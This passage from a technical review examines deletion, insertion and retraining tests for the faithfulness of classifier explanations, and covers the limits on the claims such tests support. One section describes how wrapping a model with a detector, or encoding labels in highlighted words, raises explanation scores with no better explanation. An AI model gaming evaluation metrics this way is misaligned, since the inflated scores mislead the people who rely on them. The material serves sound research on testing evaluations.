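That benchmark compared LIME with attention weights and plain gradients. LIME, the only one of the three that works by removing words, had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six of the seven datasets. When DeYoung and colleagues compared the rankings with the words people marked as evidence, attention did best on five datasets and LIME on two. That comparison tests only plausibility, but the deletion results alone cannot show whether LIME scored best because it describes the model better or because it removes words, as the test does.

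The circularity is clearest for leave-one-out, because the first step of the deletion curve repeats the measurement that leave-one-out makes. If the explanation and the test use the same replacement, no other method can produce a lower score after the first step. An investigator can also search directly for the deletion order with the smallest area under the curve, as the trained ranking networks do. Cai and colleagues cite work showing that such a search finds orders that change the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model behaves.

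Leave-one-out with grey has a fair advantage if the question is which pixels change the label when greyed out, because it measures that directly. The advantage is misleading when a researcher uses it to claim that the map shows what the network relies on in ordinary pictures, or to dismiss a method that measures something else.

### Rankings that change with the replacement

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that the choice of replacement can determine which attribution method scores best. The study computed deletion areas for more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and varied only the replacement: noise, a single value such as zero or the mean, a local change such as shuffling nearby pixels, or a filter that keeps some of the picture's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed considerably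 with the replacement, both on the ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer. Someone who wanted a particular method to score best could therefore look for a replacement that favours it.

The feature ranking that scores best on a deletion curve can depend on how deleted values are replaced. This happens even in a linear model, so the complexity of deep networks is not the cause. For example, the model f = x1 + 3·x2 gives a score of 8 when x1 = 5 and x2 = 1. Setting x1 to zero lowers the score by 5 and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 3, so the best ranking puts x1 first. If the replacement lowers each value by 0.5 instead, the score drops by 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2, so the best ranking puts x2 first.

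Setting a feature of a linear model to zero removes its weight times its value from the output. Picard and colleagues prove that ranking features by this product minimises the area under the deletion curve, and that occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input all produce this ranking. If deletion instead adds random noise to a feature, the change in output depends on the feature's weight but not its value. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, then score best. The same rankings are best for insertion.

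The second proof appears to have a sign error. Its noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises the score of any feature with a positive weight. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1 and both values are 1, for a score of 3. Adding noise to the heavier feature first gives average scores of 4 and then 4.5, while adding it to the lighter one first gives 3.5 and then 4.5. The gradient's ranking therefore has the larger, and so worse, deletion area. It would have the smaller area if the noise lowered the values. The error doesn't change the main conclusion that the best ranking depends on the products under one replacement and on the weights alone under the other.

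Across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, insertion's ranking of methods on the ResNet-50 changed much less than deletion's. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how far each edited picture was from the nearest training picture in the network's internal features. Pictures that were out-of-distribution by this measure contributed about 80 per cent of the insertion score and about 20 per cent of the deletion score. They suggest that insertion favours whichever method makes an emptied picture resemble the training pictures again in the fewest steps. If so, insertion's more stable ranking does not show which methods are most faithful.

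Some of this contrast comes from the shapes of the curves. A good deletion curve falls quickly, so most of its area comes from inputs that are still largely intact. In the example with four tokens, 79 per cent of the area under explanation A's curve has accumulated by the second deletion. A good insertion curve rises quickly and stays high, so its area accumulates throughout the steps in which most of the picture is still replacement content.

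Picard and colleagues found that the insertion area minus the deletion area also depended on the replacement once they included replacements that remove more information. Stefan Blücher and colleagues had proposed this difference as a more consistent measure.

A good replacement should remove information and keep the picture realistic. Picard and colleagues measured information removal by the fall in the logits and found that the replacements that removed more information also made the pictures less realistic. The network often gave a confident label even to a picture made entirely of replacement content, although its confidence should have been low.

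A generator that fills in deleted regions can restore the evidence that was removed. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may put the snow back.

Picard and colleagues' replacement is an image that they optimise for each network until the input to the network's last layer is zero. It had a better trade-off than the standard replacements, but the comparison favours it because the logits and the measure of strangeness both come from the network it was optimised for. Its clearer advantage is that it does not depend on the picture, so it cannot put deleted snow back.

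### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has these steps:

1. Compute an explanation for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Remove the same share of top-ranked pixels from each picture.
3. Train a new network on the edited training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test pictures. A larger fall counts in favour of the explanation.
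5. Repeat this for other shares, for each explanation method and for random rankings.

Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than random rankings. If the test were sound, many published heatmaps would be close to worthless.

The main objection to ROAR is that it measures what information is in the data, not what the original model used, as the retrained spam filter illustrated. Cai and colleagues state ROAR's hidden assumption in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If N is the set of all features, S the removed ones and y the label, the assumption is that I(N without S; y) is close to zero for a good explanation. This is reasonable only if the original model used every informative feature.

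They identify a second fault, the sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest positive attributions first, so those with strongly negative attributions stay until the end. But a feature with a negative attribution can be very informative. Suppose a pointed muzzle raises the logit for "husky" from 1 to 2 and the logit for "wolf" from 0 to 2, while the logit for "cat" stays at 0. The probability of "husky" falls from 0.58 to 0.47, so the muzzle gets a negative attribution even though it raised the husky logit. ROAR leaves the muzzle in the image, and the new network uses it to tell dogs from cats. Its accuracy therefore stays high, and the explanation scores poorly.

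One remedy is to rank features by the size of their attribution, whatever its sign. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and then retrain. High accuracy then counts in favour of the explanation. In one example using Integrated Gradients, with 90 per cent of the features removed, keeping the top-ranked tenth gave over 20 per cent higher accuracy than ROAR's removal, although the edited pictures looked similar. Removing features by attribution size gave the lowest accuracy of the three, 6 per cent below random removal. Integrated Gradients therefore looks no better than chance in one version of the test but clearly better in another.

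The shape of the mask causes a further problem. Yao Rong and colleagues found in 2022 that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal enough about the class to affect the result, as *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) recounts. If an explanation marks a bird exactly, deleting the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the hole. The explanation then scores worse under ROAR because it is precise. In a keep-and-retrain test, the same leak raises the explanation's score. This kind of leak probably helped the networks that Carter and colleagues trained on remnants of pictures.

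Rong and colleagues' own method, ROAD, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This blurs the outline of the removed area and avoids retraining. But the neighbours may contain the same evidence as the removed pixel, which was also the problem with using average colours to remove blond hair.

### Four recent repairs

Zheng and colleagues also train on edited pictures, but they choose the edits at random, so the masks contain no information about any explanation. They fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs with up to a fixed share β missing and use that copy to judge every method. To test an explanation, they remove a random part of its top-ranked features, never more than the maximum removed in training. For example, if β allows 100 missing pixels and an explanation marks 400, each test removes at most a random quarter of the marked pixels.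 They score the explanation by the average fall in accuracy.

To check the test itself, they needed explanations whose quality ranking they already knew, so they added increasing amounts of random noise to a heatmap, assuming that each addition made it worse. The table shows how well each test recovered this ranking when it removed the top-ranked features first. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and −1 means the order was completely reversed. The signs are flipped from the published ones to make the table easier to read.

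| Test | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal without retraining | −0.81 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 | 0.66 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in nearly reverse order on CIFAR-100. Random partial removal fixed most of the problem without any training, and fine-tuning helped in the hardest case. In these settings, all four tests recovered the order perfectly when they removed the least important features first, so the problem came from deleting the important ones.

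The assumption behind the check holds only if the original heatmap was good, because adding noise to a useless map cannot make it worse. The fine-tuned copy is also a different model from the one that made the decisions. The ordinary test did just as well on text classifiers, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it for models that tolerate missing words.

*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the edited images more realistic without changing the model. Its method, FUD, removes the least important pixels first and fills the gaps with a diffusion model, while the kept pixels stay fixed. To keep the diffusion model from redrawing the removed object, FUD uses the classifier's gradient to steer generation away from the class being explained. The steering starts only after about 5 per cent of the generation steps, because the gradient carries little information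 when the image is pure noise. An explanation scores well if the classifier's confidence stays high as pixels are removed.

For a ResNet-50, a detector could tell real photographs apart from the pictures produced by ordinary insertion and deletion tests with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For FUD's pictures, the score was 0.69. The curves were also smoother with FUD. Integrated Gradients' score rose from 0.22 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 means that confidence fell at every step.

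Neither result shows that FUD ranks explanations correctly, because a poor explanation can also produce a smooth curve. Zhu and colleagues also report better image quality, but measures such as PSNR compare the edited picture with the original, so a fill that restored the deleted evidence would score highest. The steering is also risky because it pushes the fill against the class, much as an attacker would. They avoid testing unimportant features alone because the steering could then amplify adversarial effects. Each fill takes a few seconds per picture.

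*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) deliberately uses adversarial changes to remove features. It first makes an altered copy of the whole input, changing each value only within a set limit, that reduces the model's accuracy to about chance. It then removes a feature by replacing its value with the one from the altered copy, which avoids introducing large black areas.

Hsieh and colleagues compared AIM with replacement by zeros and with ROAD's interpolation on images, sound and electrical recordings of the brain. In each of the six kinds of data, the explanation method that scored best under AIM differed from the best under both of the others. A test should rank explanation methods the same way whether the most or the least important features are removed first, and AIM was the most consistent in 30 of 48 settings. Consistency is weak evidence, as insertion's stable rankings show, and they acknowledge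 that it does not guarantee an unbiased test. AIM's altered values come from the model's gradient, so it may also favour explanations based on gradients, just as grey squares favour occlusion.

Their other check uses random rankings, for which removing the "most important" features should do no more damage than removing the "least important". AIM generally came closest to this. But both ends of a random ranking are random sets of features, so the two results must agree on average under any replacement. A gap is a sign of too few random rankings, not of a biased replacement.

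Random sets are more useful as rivals to the explanation. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the top fifth of the tokens and ask whether they hold up the score better than random sets of the same size under the same replacement. Damage that any deletion of that size would cause then affects both sides. They measure the share of the score that survives:

retention = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty)) / (s(whole text) − s(empty))

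In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a review scores 0.78, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone score 0.72, and an empty text scores 0.50. The retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If this beats 46 of 50 random sets, the win rate is 92 per cent, which they call strong faithfulness. Their significance formula divides one plus the number of random sets that do at least as well by one plus the number drawn. This gives 5/51, or 0.098, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. To get below that limit with 50 draws, an explanation can lose or tie at most once.

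One study tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, either deleting the other tokens or replacing them with text from other examples. In an extreme case, for one Llama model on sentence pairs, the win rate of attention was 86.4 per cent with deletion and 42.6 per cent with replacement text. The median gap between the two methods on short texts was 1.7 percentage points. On long film reviews, replacement text usually gave the higher win rate.

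Basu and Chakraborty also report that 18 of the 56 English results with deletion, nearly a third, were worse than random. Most of these were only just below 50 per cent, and only two were below 40, so it is fairer to say that many explanations were hard to tell from random choices. The random sets were needed to show this, because a retention of 0.6 looks respectable on its own, even when random tokens achieve the same.

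| Repair | What it changes | Evidence in its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Fidelity | Fine-tunes one copy on random masks, then removes random parts of the explanation | Recovers the order of deliberately worsened heatmaps | Tests a copy of the model |
| FUD | Fills gaps with a diffusion model steered away from the class | Edited pictures are harder to tell from real ones | Slow, and the steering may act like an attack |
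| AIM | Copies values from an adversarial version of the input | Most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings | May favour gradient methods |
| ICE | Compares with random token sets under several replacements | Exposes explanations no better than chance | About 50 times the computation |

### Raising the score without a better explanation

A deletion score depends on both the model and the explanation, so changing the model can raise it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, trained a detector to recognise whether a text was intact, contained only an explanation's words, or had lost those words. They wrapped an ordinary classifier with this detector. The wrapper passed intact texts to the classifier. It returned full confidence in the original label if only the explanation's words remained, and zero if those words were missing.

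The predictions and explanations for ordinary film reviews stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose sharply:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random words scored better than every real explanation of the unwrapped model. Sufficiency hardly changed, because the classifier was already 85.8 per cent confident on average when given only the explanation.

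The test was right in one sense, since the wrapped model does respond more strongly to the deletions, but the higher score does not describe how either model handles a normal review. The trick also requires control of the model, so it cannot help one explanation method beat another on the same fixed classifier. It could, however, help a company present its classifier as easier to explain than a competitor's.

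Training a separate classifier to score explanations doesn't remove the problem. The EVAL-X metric uses one, trained on randomly masked texts, to predict the label from the explanation's words alone. Hsia and colleagues got optimal scores by letting the choice of words encode the label, for instance by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. A bird-shaped hole in an image reveals the label in the same way.

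Comparisons between models can mislead even when nobody manipulates the scores. Crothers and colleagues masked words in order of importance until the label changed, and gave each model a higher score the fewer words this took. On Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally good at detecting toxicity, but BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8. RoBERTa's label never changed for 86 per cent of the comments, compared with 9 per cent for BERT. About nine in ten comments were inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic, so keeping the label was usually right. RoBERTa's low score therefore partly reflects correct behaviour and is a poor measure of the quality of its explanations.

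### Running a fair comparison

These results suggest the following procedure for comparing explanation methods:

1. Fix one model, one set of inputs, one class per input and one scale for the score. Do not compare areas across models.
2. Choose at least two replacements that fail in different ways, including one that none of the competing methods uses. Choose them before looking at any results.
3. Remove the same number of features from every explanation at each step. If a method marks whole regions, compare it with random regions of similar shape as well as with scattered pixels, because one large hole and many small ones damage a picture differently.
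4. Include random rankings and plain leave-one-out as references. A new method that cannot beat leave-one-out under an unfamiliar replacement has not yet justified its extra cost.
5. Run the test in both directions, removing the most important features first and then the least important first. Publish the curves with the areas, along with the score for a fully emptied input.
6. Test the test. Mix increasing amounts of noise into an explanation that has already beaten the random rankings, and check that its result gets steadily worse. If it doesn't, change the replacement or remove fewer features at a time.
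7. Compare the methods input by input and report the uncertainty of the average difference. If the winner changes with the replacement, report a separate winner for each.
8. If the model tolerates missing features badly, repeat the comparison on a copy fine-tuned with random masks, and report those results as results about the copy.

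## Which claims about a model a deletion result supports

People can read too much into an explanation even when it does well in a fair comparison. Suppose blurring the dog's head in a photograph cuts a classifier's score for "husky" from 0.9 to 0.2. People use results like this to support at least five claims.

| Claim | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This edit changes this output | None |
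| The model relies on the head | Control regions and a second replacement |
| The model reaches its answer through what the head shows | Narrower edits, and tests inside the network |
| A person would also point to the head | Judgements from people who have not seen the result |
| The head matters for telling huskies apart in the world | Data from outside the model |

### From one edit to reliance on a region

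The two runs establish the first claim only for this photograph, this blur and this score. That is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a smudge on the lens could change the label.

The claim that the model relies on the head also applies to edits other than blurring. It is supported only if the score also drops when the head is replaced with something other than a blur, and if blurring the head lowers the score much more than blurring equal areas elsewhere. Even then, the claim holds only for this photograph. Claiming that the classifier recognises huskies by their heads requires testing many photographs.

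For text, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a low-effort way to check for reliance on a suspected cue across a whole dataset. It selects examples that contain the cue but whose correct label contradicts it, such as negative reviews that mention a director whose films usually get praise. If the model classifies these reviews as positive more often than reviews without the cue, it may rely on the director's name. Reviews that mention the director could differ in other ways, so the method uses this check only to decide which cues to test with edited texts.

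*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out that a heatmap shows where to look but not what the model responds to there. It can show that the ears matter, but not whether the model responds to their pointed shape or their width. Edits that change one property at a time can narrow this down, as when Wagner and colleagues swapped the colours of school buses.

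### Whether the score takes the same route through the network

A model can give the same answer through different internal features. Zhang and McMillan show this with masks optimised for the insertion test. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for five masks that keep between 10 and 90 per cent of the picture, each containing all the smaller ones, and averages them to rank every pixel.

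They then test whether the resulting score still depends on the features behind the original prediction:

1. In a late layer of the network, find the channel whose removal lowers the intact picture's score most, and switch it off. A channel is a group of internal units that respond to the same pattern at different places.
2. Repeat until the intact picture's score has fallen to half or less.
3. Run the insertion test again with the same channels off.
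4. Divide the new insertion area by the old one. This ratio, ρ, is the share of the score that survives.

| Masks | Insertion area, VGG16 | Share surviving, VGG16 | Insertion area, ResNet50 | Share surviving, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.729 | 79% | 0.849 | 82% |
| Eight established methods | 0.431 to 0.487 | 36 to 42% | 0.480 to 0.566 | 38 to 46% |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 36% | 0.590 | 42% |
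| EQO with looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 42% | 0.626 | 46% |

Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 left more than 99 per cent of the score, so the number of channels does not explain the losses. The search for channels stops once the intact picture has lost at least half its score. Pictures masked by the established methods also keep less than half. Those masked by EQO keep far more, so they must activate the remaining channels more strongly than the intact picture does. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. An ordinary insertion score cannot reveal it, and EQO had the best insertion scores of all the methods.

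Their fix, ClipGrad, restricts the steps the search can take. The strict version blocks any step that would push an internal unit further from its value on the original picture. The looser version only stops the search from switching on units that were inactive on the original picture. Both versions bring the surviving share back to the ordinary range and still give higher insertion areas than the established methods.

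However, a normal ρ does not show that a mask is reliable. When Zhang and McMillan started from an all-black picture on VGG16, EQO produced the requested class in 94.7 per cent of attempts, and strict ClipGrad reduced this to 0.1 per cent. A third version of ClipGrad had a normal ρ of 0.424 on the same network but still produced the requested class in 95.2 per cent of attempts.

Most of the evidence from ρ comes from one late layer. Two earlier layers of VGG16 gave similar results. EQO kept 82 to 92 per cent of its score and the other methods kept 24 to 66 per cent, depending on when the search for channels stopped. The probe did not separate the methods on a vision transformer, where it hides image patches instead of channels. EQO kept 45 per cent there, and two established methods kept 46 and 47 per cent.

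The probe is itself a deletion test, so it has the usual problem of choosing a replacement for what it deletes. Setting a channel to zero can put the network in an internal state it never normally reaches, and replacing the channel with its average sometimes gave ratios above one. Zhang and McMillan accept that their measures can rank methods but cannot certify any of them.

Unlike EQO, blurring a box over a husky's head leaves no freedom to build patterns, so this kind of rerouting is unlikely. But the drop from 0.9 to 0.2 still doesn't show what happened inside the network. Its response to husky faces may have weakened, or the blur may have strengthened its response to another class. Investigators who haven't looked inside the network should not make claims about how the blur caused the drop.

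### What a person would point to

People often treat a deletion result as confirmed when it picks out the part they would have chosen. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely deletion results match people's choices. For 1,327 pairs of a photograph and a label, such as "diagonal" or "symmetric", three experts with training in art or design marked the regions that made the label apply. The researchers then removed the marked regions, and several alternatives, from the input of a classifier trained on the same labels. They measured overlap with the experts' regions on a scale from 0 to 1.

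| Region removed | Drop in logit, blur | Drop in logit, average colour | Overlap with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' region | 1.02 | 2.03 | 1.00 |
| Random region of equal area | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Region drawn by a trained network | 1.16 | 2.80 | 0.60 |
| Up to three automatic segments, picked to match the experts | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Whole picture | 2.31 | 4.08 | 0.41 |

Deleting the experts' regions caused a drop five to six times as large as deleting random regions of the same size, under both replacements. This is good evidence that the classifier uses much of what the experts marked. But the trained network's regions caused larger drops while matching the experts' regions less closely, and the automatic segments matched more closely but caused only about half the drop. The size of a drop therefore does not reliably predict which regions people would choose.

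Part of the trained network's advantage may come from the size of its regions, since on average 39 per cent of each one lay outside the experts' region. Deleting random regions of the same size would settle this, but the comparison includes that control only for the experts' regions. Blurring may also be a weak way to remove composition. Blurring the whole picture took only 26 per cent of the predictions below the classifier's threshold, compared with 76 per cent when the picture was replaced with the average colour, probably because blurring preserves the layout of a photograph.

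The gap can be much wider in text. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. One of their explanation methods, MaRC, searches for a short set of passages that preserves the prediction when kept and eliminates it when removed. It had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores of the nine methods compared, 0.61 and 0.78, where higher is better. Random passages scored 0.25 and 0.45.

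A lawyer then read the selected passages for ten cases and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. MaRC's passages failed both tests in seven cases. Passages from a second method, which picks the best of several attributions for each text, failed both in nine. Many passages were fragments, such as "stated that, based". Another lawyer had marked whole paragraphs for the same cases, and these contained fewer words in total than MaRC's passages.

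These rates are rough because they come from ten cases and one judge. The classifier may actually respond to fragments, so the rates don't show that MaRC was wrong about it. But MaRC's scores are weak evidence that the classifier responds this way, because MaRC's search optimises much the same quantities that the scores measure. In a retraining test, simple attention weights did better than either method.

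In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) computed deletion scores for words that people had marked as evidence. Across six datasets, removing these words lowered RoBERTa's probability for its prediction by only about 0.3 to 0.5 on average. In five of the six datasets, keeping only the marked words preserved RoBERTa's predictions less well than those of simpler, less accurate models.

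Their examples show why the words people mark as evidence can score badly. One comment contained two personal attacks, and the annotator marked only one. Removing the marked attack lowered the probability by only 0.001, because the other was enough to support the prediction. In another example, a person needs only the marked words "sits" and "laying" to see that two sentences contradict each other, but the model could not reach its answer from those words alone.

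A model's default answer can also make evidence look better than it is. When a comment contained no attack, annotators marked nothing, and the model labelled an empty text "no attack", so the empty selection looked almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the sufficiency score against the score for an empty text, much as ICE does.

### What matters in the world

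Running a model cannot show that a feature matters outside the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, stamped a watermark on 80 per cent of a set of dog pictures and 20 per cent of a set of cat pictures, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. On new pictures stamped the same way, the networks ranked a random dog above a random cat 92 per cent of the time. This fell to 79 per cent when the watermark was equally common on both animals, so the networks had clearly learned to use it. Removing the watermark from a dog picture would probably lower the score for "dog", even though watermarks have nothing to do with dogs.

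A good model can depend on a feature that carries no information about the answer on its own. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus interference and reads 7, while a second records only the interference and reads 4. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first and returns 3. Replacing the second reading with its average of 0 changes the output to 7, so a deletion test rates the second sensor as important, even though its reading alone can't be used to estimate the signal.

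A claim about disease, credit or dogs needs evidence from data or experiments on those things. For instance, a model's accuracy at a second hospital with different scanners is better evidence about a suspicious mark on an X-ray than any number of deletions on X-rays from the first.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

People often explain a classifier's decisions to catch it using a cue like the watermark. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models with known shortcuts, including a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm each shortcut, they added the cue to pictures without it and counted how often the label switched to the associated class. They classed a model as defective if the label switched in more than 85 per cent of cases, and as normal if it switched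 in fewer than 10 per cent.

They then compared heatmaps from four gradient methods with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On X-rays of hands, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the model that used the tag and still 0.46 to 0.61 for the model that ignored it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a shortcut. On dog pictures, the plain gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the model that used it (0.71).

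Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warned about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
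| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people less favorable toward the defective model, but a rating of 3 is only neutral. Only people who were given both a warning and scores for named concepts tended to reject the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the wider conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

Adebayo and colleagues' study included no deletion-based explanations, but Colin and colleagues included occlusion in experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied pictures with a model's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for new pictures without heatmaps. One model told huskies from wolves by the background. Over three rounds with this model, people who had studied occlusion maps were right 71.0, 75.7 and 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9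 per cent for people who had seen no maps. Grad-CAM maps helped more than occlusion maps.

No heatmap method helped people on the task with two similar species of fox. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted parts looked alike in both classes, which fits their point that heatmaps show where the important features are but not what they are. Good deletion scores did not predict usefulness. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people.

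Snow behind a wolf is large, familiar and present in the picture. Other cues are harder to catch:

- Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained networks to change their label when a small patch appeared, such as a smiley face that turned any picture into a "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. They ran 16 attribution tools on pictures that contained a patch. Most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector.
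- Clark and colleagues found that five attribution methods, none based on deletion, highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it. Its mere presence explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance that area received. Its link to the class during training explained at most 3 per cent.
- A cue can also work by its absence. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch and then often called sheep without the patch cows. No deletion from such a picture can expose the patch, because it isn't there to delete.

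Deletion should in principle do better than a gradient map on a watermark that the network ignores, because removing the watermark should leave the score unchanged. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which hides whole concepts in a picture instead of patches, provides some support for this. The researchers trained models with 11 strengths of an artificial shortcut. The average size of the concept attributions correlated with the accuracy gap that the shortcut caused, at 0.85 on one image collection and 0.82 on another. However, this compares models with each other and does not show that a person looking at one model would notice anything.

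Confirming a suspected shortcut is much easier than thinking of it. An investigator should therefore first collect candidate shortcuts, from the training pictures and from people who know how the data was produced, and then test each one by adding it as well as removing it.

### A model report

The report below describes the husky result, with invented figures for the controls.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
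| Input | One photograph, which the classifier labels "husky" |
| Score | Probability of "husky", 0.90 for the intact picture (log-odds 2.20) |
| Area removed | The dog's head, 12 per cent of the picture, outlined by hand before the first run |
| First replacement | Blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The score falls to 0.20 (log-odds −1.39) |
| Random control | 50 areas of the same shape and size that avoid the head, also blurred. Average score 0.87, lowest 0.78 |
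| Second replacement | Five generated backgrounds, each checked by eye. Average score 0.31, range 0.24 to 0.40 |
| Control for the second replacement | The same 50 areas, with one generated fill each. Average score 0.88, lowest 0.81 |
| Conclusion | In this photograph, the "husky" score depends strongly on something in the head region. Removing the head lowers it far more than removing an equal area elsewhere, under both replacements |

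The conclusion refers to "something in the head region" because no run tested the ears, eyes and fur separately. It uses "depends on" because nobody tested whether the head alone would be enough to keep the label. If the score had stayed at 0.85 with the generated backgrounds, the results would support only the claim that "blurring the head lowers the score", with a note that the blur itself may be responsible. If deleting one control area had lowered the score to 0.25, the report should show where that area was.
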